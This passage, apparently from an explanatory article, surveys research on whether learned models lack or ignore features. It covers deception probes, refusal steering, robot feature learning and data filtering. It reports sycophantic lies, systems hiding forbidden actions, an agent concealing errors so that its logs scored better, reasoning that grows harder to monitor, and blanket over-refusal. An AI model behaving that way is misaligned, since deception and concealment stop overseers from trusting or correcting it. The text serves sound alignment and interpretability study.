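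Four of the five probes scored above 0.95 on the AI Liar dataset, but the best score was 0.706 on the dataset in which a model plays a role that involves deceiving someone. The paper's proposed explanation is that honest and deceptive examples in the training data and AI Liar contain exactly the same answer and differ only in the instructions before it, whereas in the role-playing data the deception is in what the model says. A probe could therefore have done well on the training data and AI Liar by detecting an instruction to deceive, without encoding anything about deception itself.

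The safety group Apollo Research built a probe for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model that scored 0.964 on the same role-playing data. The paper suggests that larger models may represent truth more clearly, which would support the view that capability helps, but one comparison between two separately built probes can't establish this.

### Moral judgement and well-being

The ethical statements in the study by Ying and colleagues came from a collection of everyday behaviour that people generally recognise as right or wrong. The probes' success shows that the model encodes this consensus, but not that it would agree with people about a case nobody has considered. On contested questions people disagree, so there is no single human view for the model to match.

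A user's long-term well-being is even harder to probe for, because training a probe requires labels. Someone who reads a conversation can check whether the chatbot got a date wrong, but usually can't tell whether the user was better off a month later. If developers instead label conversations by how satisfied the user seemed, they may train a probe for satisfaction and mistake it for a probe for well-being. To tell the two apart, they would need conversations that pleased users but harmed them, along with records of what happened afterwards.

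### Harmfulness and refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots represent harmfulness separately from refusal. Earlier research had found a single direction in chatbots' activations that controls whether they refuse a request, and people often assumed that this direction also represented harmfulness.

Zhao and colleagues showed this by *steering*, which means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs. When they steered along the harmfulness direction, models interpreted harmless instructions as harmful. When they steered along the refusal direction, models tended to refuse, but their judgement of whether the instruction was harmful didn't reverse. They also note that a model can judge a request to be harmless and still refuse it.

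Refusals are therefore a poor guide to whether a model understands harm. A model may refuse every question about poisons because it is reacting to the word "poison", and it may answer a dangerous question even though it has recognised the danger. The steering experiments are stronger evidence than a probe would be, but they establish an effect on the model's judgement of harm, which is only one of the things that determine what it does.

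### When behaviour doesn't follow the concept

Sycophantic lies are a clear case of a model encoding a concept without acting on it. The model gave its own answer when nobody pressed it, then abandoned that answer to agree with a confident user. A probe trained on such cases could tell the lies from the honest answers with an AUC above 0.95, so the model encoded the difference even when it lied.

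A model may encode a general concept that a probe can find, yet the concept might have little influence because the model relies on narrower versions of it when answering questions. Steering experiments by Ying and colleagues suggest this explanation. Steering along a truth direction specific to one domain made the model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while steering along the general truth direction made its performance slightly worse.

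Something similar may happen when developers try to train good character into a model. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that alignment training at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude's training data surely covers honesty and kindness well enough for it to describe them in any setting, so a missing concept is an unlikely explanation. Training may instead strengthen a narrow version of each trait and leave the general one without much influence. That would fit the steering results, but nobody has shown that it happens.

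Lindsey also mentions cases in which Claude and other systems tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. These systems may have known that people would object, but they could also have learned to hide their actions without any concept of disapproval. The agent in the CUDA example learned to hide its errors because silent logs scored better. We can tell which explanation is right only by examining the model's internals.

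A model's written reasoning is becoming less useful for this purpose. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than a predecessor's. Anthropic's team is therefore putting more work into methods that read activations directly. Those methods will have the same problem as the truth and deception probes, because the behaviour developers most want to catch is unlikely to resemble their labelled examples.

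## Ways to supply a missing feature

Once tests show that a model lacks a feature, developers have to find out where it was lost. A better camera won't help if the network fails to encode what the camera already shows, and teaching won't help a robot tell full cups from empty ones if all its measurements are the same for both.

### New inputs for what the agent can't observe

If a variable is missing from the agent's observations, developers have to add a sensor, a record or a memory. Some sensors are needed only during teaching. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people could use pressure sensors to show a robot how hard to grip different objects. The robot could later work without them if its camera shows enough to predict the right force, such as whether the object is an egg or a tin. Otherwise it needs the sensors permanently.

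Remembering past observations can also supply missing information, but those observations reveal the agent's previous action, which an imitator may learn to repeat. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) proposes training a second network to detect the previous action in the imitator's representation, while the imitator learns to make that detection fail. To use this method, developers have to know which misleading information to remove.

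### Teaching one feature at a time

When the observations contain the variable but the representation doesn't, a person can teach the feature directly. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, do this with *feature traces*, which are movements along which the missing feature steadily declines. For a robot that carries coffee over a laptop, the method works as follows:

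1. The owner pushes the arm away. No known feature explains the push, so the robot's confidence falls below a threshold and it asks for traces.
2. The owner places the arm above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and moves it away until the distance seems safe. They repeat this in other directions and from other heights.
3. The robot trains a small neural network, $\phi_\psi(s)$, to give each state $s$ a value between 0 and 1 that falls along every trace.
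4. It adds this network to its list of features, with a weight of zero.
5. It returns to the original push, updates the weight and plans a new path.

The third step uses the Bradley–Terry formula with the feature's value in place of the reward:

$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{e^{\phi_\psi(s)}}{e^{\phi_\psi(s)} + e^{\phi_\psi(s')}}.$$

Every earlier state in a trace should have a higher feature value than every later one. To make traces consistent with each other, the robot also treats all their starting points as equal to one another, and does the same for their end points. A trace of 39 states, the average in one of the paper's experiments, gives 741 ordered pairs. Ten such traces give 7,410, plus 90 comparisons between starts and between ends, so a few minutes of guidance produce 7,500 training examples.

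In the last step, suppose the push lowered the total closeness to the laptop from 6 to 2. At a learning rate of 0.1, the penalty on closeness rises from 0 to 0.4. Before it had the closeness feature, the robot couldn't learn this from the same push because it had no closeness weight to change.

### Comparison with learning the reward all at once

The usual alternative is to collect full demonstrations and train a network to learn the whole reward from the raw observations. Bobu and her co-authors compared the two approaches on a real robot arm. Its raw state consisted of 27 numbers for the positions of its joints and the objects around it, plus the orientation of its hand. In each of three tasks, the robot already had one relevant feature and one irrelevant one, and had to learn a third, which was distance from a laptop, the table or a person. The network trained on demonstrations also received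 the known features, and its demonstrations were longer than the traces, averaging 61 states to their 39.

The reward learned from traces was closer to the true reward in every task and with every amount of data. The competing method's error didn't consistently fall as it received more demonstrations. When the researchers planned movements between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions, the reward learned from traces also produced movements that scored better under the true reward.

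With a trace, a person has to convey only what matters, while a demonstration also has to show how much it matters. Traces also cover bad states that a good demonstration avoids, such as the arm being directly above the laptop. Bobu and Peng add that people are poor at giving numerical labels for a feature, whereas a trace only requires them to put states in order.

In a simulated version, 12 people new to the method taught the same three features with ten traces each. Their features were much closer to the experts' than to random ones. The rewards built on these features were also more accurate than those the rival method learned from expert demonstrations on the real robot, although experts supplied the corrections that set the weights. All 12 people had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. Bobu and colleagues say they still need to test whether people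 can teach a feature they have only implicitly in mind when they correct a robot.

The method can also come before ordinary demonstrations, as in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), where a person first teaches each feature separately with traces and then demonstrates how to combine them.

### Marking what matters in a demonstration

An imitator has no reward to extend, so CIVIL changes what its network encodes. Dai and colleagues start from a robot that learns to pick up a cup which always has a bowl beside it. "Go to the cup" and "go to the right of the bowl" then fit every demonstration equally well. In a linear version, let $Z$ be the recorded inputs and $W^*$ the correct weights. If $ZV = 0$ for some $V$, then

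$$Z(W^* + V) = ZW^*,$$

so the data can't distinguish $W^*$ from $W^* + V$. When someone moves the bowl, the two give different actions.

The person shows the robot which objects matter by sticking small printed markers on them and describing the task aloud, for example "pick up the cup". In the first phase of training, part of the representation learns to predict the markers' positions. The rest learns by imitating the person's actions from images in which everything except the marked or named objects is blacked out. In the second phase, a new encoder learns to produce the same features from complete images, so the finished robot needs no markers or spoken hints. The researchers also edit the markers out of the training images.

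In a simulated task, robots had to pick up a block that was always on the left or right of the table in the demonstrations. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always succeeded when the block was in the middle, while the other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. The gap was smaller when the block was in a familiar area, where CIVIL succeeded more than 80% of the time and the others more than 50%.

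Marking objects takes time that people could spend on more demonstrations, so a further study gave ten people five minutes with each method to teach a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. They gave about 11 ordinary demonstrations, or about nine with markers and speech. The researchers pooled the demonstrations and trained each method on about seven minutes of data. CIVIL succeeded more than 77% of the time and ordinary cloning about 40%. These figures come from three training runs with nine test arrangements each. Eight of the ten participants had used robots before.

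The method depends on people naming everything relevant. If someone forgets to mention the indicator light on the coffee machine, training blacks it out along with the clutter, and the robot ends up missing another feature.

### Using preferences to train the encoder

Some preferences are easier to recognise than to describe. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu et al., 2024) gives the example of a robot that picks up a bag of crisps by squeezing the middle, when its owner would rather it held the edge. The paper's method, RAPL, uses the owner's comparisons only to train the visual encoder, whereas ordinary RLHF would use them to learn the visual features and the reward together.

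The owner ranks three videos, and training then adjusts the encoder so that the best video is closer to the second-best than to the worst. To measure the distance between two videos, the method uses *optimal transport*, which matches their frames so that the total difference between matched frames is as small as possible. The reward needs no further training, because it is based on how closely a new frame matches frames from a video the owner liked.

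Tian and colleagues first tested RAPL with a simulated evaluator and a simulated robot arm that had to push blocks to a goal together instead of one at a time. With 150 rankings, RAPL reached a success rate of about 70%, while no other method got much above 10%. Several of the other methods used the same matching rule with encoders that hadn't learned from the rankings, so the rule alone can't explain the result. Ordinary RLHF with the same rankings produced an encoder that responded to the robot's arm and the background. With only 25 rankings, RAPL still reached about 45%.

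They then used RAPL to adjust policies on a real robot. RAPL learned a reward from 20 human rankings per task, and this reward was used to generate 200 artificial rankings for further training. The table shows how often the robot's behaviour matched the user's preference.

| Source of the rankings | Cup | Fork | Crisps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary RLHF reward, 20 human rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
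| Ordinary RLHF reward, 60 human rankings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| RAPL reward, 20 human rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 100 human rankings used directly | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Each score comes from 15 arrangements of the objects, so a difference of 0.1 amounts to one or two trials. The advantage over ordinary RLHF with 20 rankings is much larger.

In the simulations, RAPL trained only the last layer of an encoder pretrained on ordinary photographs. If the earlier layers merge two situations, the aliasing proof applies and no ranking can separate them. RAPL can strengthen a faint feature, but developers would have to train more of the network to restore one that the earlier layers lost.

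### Language models that propose features

A spoken correction can identify a feature much faster than a set of traces. FLEX, the method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, uses a language model to turn a correction into up to three changes to the robot's features. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the model checks whether the current features explain the complaint. If they don't, it names a new feature and writes code to compute it. It can then broaden the feature from laptops to all electronics, and remove features that no longer matter. The robot still learns the weight of each feature from demonstrations.

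The paper compares FLEX with a method that only adds features and one that starts with a long list and only removes them. In a simple navigation task that required all three changes, FLEX scored 0.99, where 1 is the best possible behaviour, compared with 0.83 for the method that only removes features and 0.69 for the one that only adds them. In a longer test with a simulated arm, the competing methods got worse as corrections accumulated, partly because they collected misleading features.

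Twelve people who tried the methods rated FLEX significantly better at understanding their intent. However, the researchers had told them what to prefer, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and a language model can easily guess the reason for that. The researchers acknowledge that FLEX breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. The code can also use only what the robot measures, so it can't supply a feature that depends on a missing sensor.

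*Masked IRL* (2025) also combines language with demonstrations. It trains a single reward model that takes the person's words as an input and generalises across preferences, rather than editing a list of features.

### Training data that makes a concept clearer

Developers can change a large language model's training data before they start to correct its behavior. They often filter out toxic text, reasonably assuming that a model trained on less abuse will produce less. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this filtering also makes toxicity harder to suppress later.

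They suspected that a rare concept gets a poorly separated place in the model's activations. If $v_i$ is the direction of length 1 that represents feature $i$, they define its *entanglement* as

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

At an entanglement of 0.8, moving the activations one unit along the toxicity direction also moves them 0.8 units along another feature's direction, or its opposite. Suppressing toxicity would then damage that other feature. In a tiny transformer that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as the researchers added more training data for it.

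They then trained language models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. When 4chan made up 25% of the data, linear probes for toxicity were on average about 0.9 percentage points more accurate than in the model trained only on clean text. The gain was small, but more of the model's components became especially good at detecting toxicity.

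Later correction worked best when about 10% of the training text was toxic. The table compares this mixture with clean data after correction by either steering, which shifts activations away from toxicity, or direct preference optimisation (DPO). Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and a higher loss means the model predicts ordinary text less well.

| Training data and correction | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
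|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, none | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| 10% toxic, none | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic, medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| Clean, DPO | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
| 10% toxic, DPO | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |

The two steered models can be compared fairly because their losses are similar. The one trained on toxic text was far less toxic on one set of prompts but slightly more toxic on the other. The DPO results are more convincing, because toxicity fell much further on both sets with almost no extra loss. Ordinary fine-tuning on good examples gained little from the toxic data, with ToxiGen scores of 39.27 for the clean model and 37.62 for the 10% model.

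Without any correction, the model trained on 4chan data was clearly worse than the clean model. Probes could find the concept of toxicity in the clean model too. The study therefore supports only the limited conclusion that more examples of a concept can make a model's representation of it clearer, and that some later corrections then work better.

### When filtering works

A result in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) seems to point the other way. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. The strongest filter removed about 8% of all documents. The models had little knowledge of the subject, and their other abilities didn't noticeably suffer. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much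 as the best existing safeguards could withstand.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on what developers want to suppress. Precise scientific facts appear in a small share of documents, so a model that never reads them can't easily work the facts out. Toxicity is a tendency that requires no precise knowledge, and a model may have to understand it to avoid it. They also tested models from another project that had filtered harmful text more generally, but these didn't consistently resist further training better than unfiltered ones.

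Nobody has established where the line between knowledge and tendencies falls. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. It hypothesises that its results will extend to filtering meant to reduce misalignment, such as removing stories about misaligned AI. *DETER* (2026) describes token-level filtering as better at preserving other knowledge and increasingly effective as models get larger. Neither claim shows that token-level filtering can remove a tendency.

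Filtering can also make a model worse at supervising others. A reward model trained without information about dangerous biology may fail to penalise an answer that explains it. Supplying the missing information in the prompt might help, since O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use it there, although this also makes filtering a weaker safeguard.

### Are extra features harmful?

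Developers could give an agent every feature they can think of. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots with irrelevant extra features still did better than blindly obedient ones, which supports this approach. But de Haan and colleagues found that an extra input could severely worsen an imitator's performance. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions.

Milli and her co-authors drew every feature of every action independently at random, with new draws in each round. An irrelevant feature therefore had no lasting relationship with a relevant one. The reward was a weighted sum of the features, and the robot's actions didn't affect which situations came next. Under these conditions, the robot can learn from enough orders that an irrelevant feature has a weight of zero. In a driving recording, by contrast, the brake light closely tracks the driver's reason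 for braking, and that relationship changes when the imitator takes over.

A linear example shows how much this matters. Suppose two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each have variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.99 in training. A person's rating is $x_1$ plus random noise with variance 1, so $x_2$ is irrelevant. A least-squares fit then predicts $x_1$ with roughly these average squared errors, compared with an error of 1 from always guessing the average.

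| Inputs | Ratings | Error if the correlation holds | Error if it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real reason only | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Both | 100 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| Correlate only | 100 | 0.03 | 2.0 |
| Real reason only | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Both | 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| Correlate only | 10,000 | 0.02 | 2.0 |

With 100 ratings, the extra input does almost no harm while the correlation lasts, but makes the model useless once the correlation ends. With 10,000 ratings, the model with both inputs has recovered, but the model without the real reason hasn't improved, and more ratings would never help it. A missing feature is therefore worse in the long run, though an extra one can be just as dangerous when data are scarce.

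More data solves the problem here only because the model measures the real reason exactly, can represent the right rule, and has data on some cases in which the two inputs differ. If the correlation were perfect, as with the cup and the bowl, more examples of the same kind would not help. If the real reason were noisy or hard to compute, the model would still give the correlate some weight.

Adding features increases the number of examples needed, even when the features are independent. With $d$ such features, $N$ examples and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the average prediction error is about $d\sigma^2/N$, so twice as many features require twice as many examples for the same error. Dai and colleagues say that the requirement grows exponentially, but the variance they derive implies linear growth.

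Developers can therefore start with a large set of features, as long as they also collect cases in which those features vary independently and remove the ones that don't matter for the task. Bobu and Peng suggest letting people point out which features are relevant each time. The FLEX results fit this advice, since removing features from a long list worked better than only adding them, and doing both worked best.

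### When nobody can name the feature

People can sometimes teach a feature that they can't put into words. The owner of the crisps, for example, only has to recognise the better video. Feature traces don't require a name for the feature either, but the person has to know in which direction it decreases. Bobu and her co-authors cite comfort as a feature that people might care about but not know how to teach.

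A robot can help by telling people in ordinary language which of its features it is unsure about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, requests explained this way recovered the reward better than random requests did, but they can't cover a feature the robot lacks.

Varied corrections can eventually reveal that a feature is missing, but they don't identify it. Bobu and Peng suggest that before robots start work, they show people what they have learned, through simulated behaviour or a description. Someone who never thought to mention a laptop may notice the problem when the simulated robot carries a cup over it.

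None of this helps if the evaluators don't know that the variable matters. If a drug interaction causes harm a month later and nobody has connected the two, no ranking, trace or spoken correction will reflect it. Developers would need records of what happened to patients afterwards, and someone would have to look for what the patients who did badly had in common.
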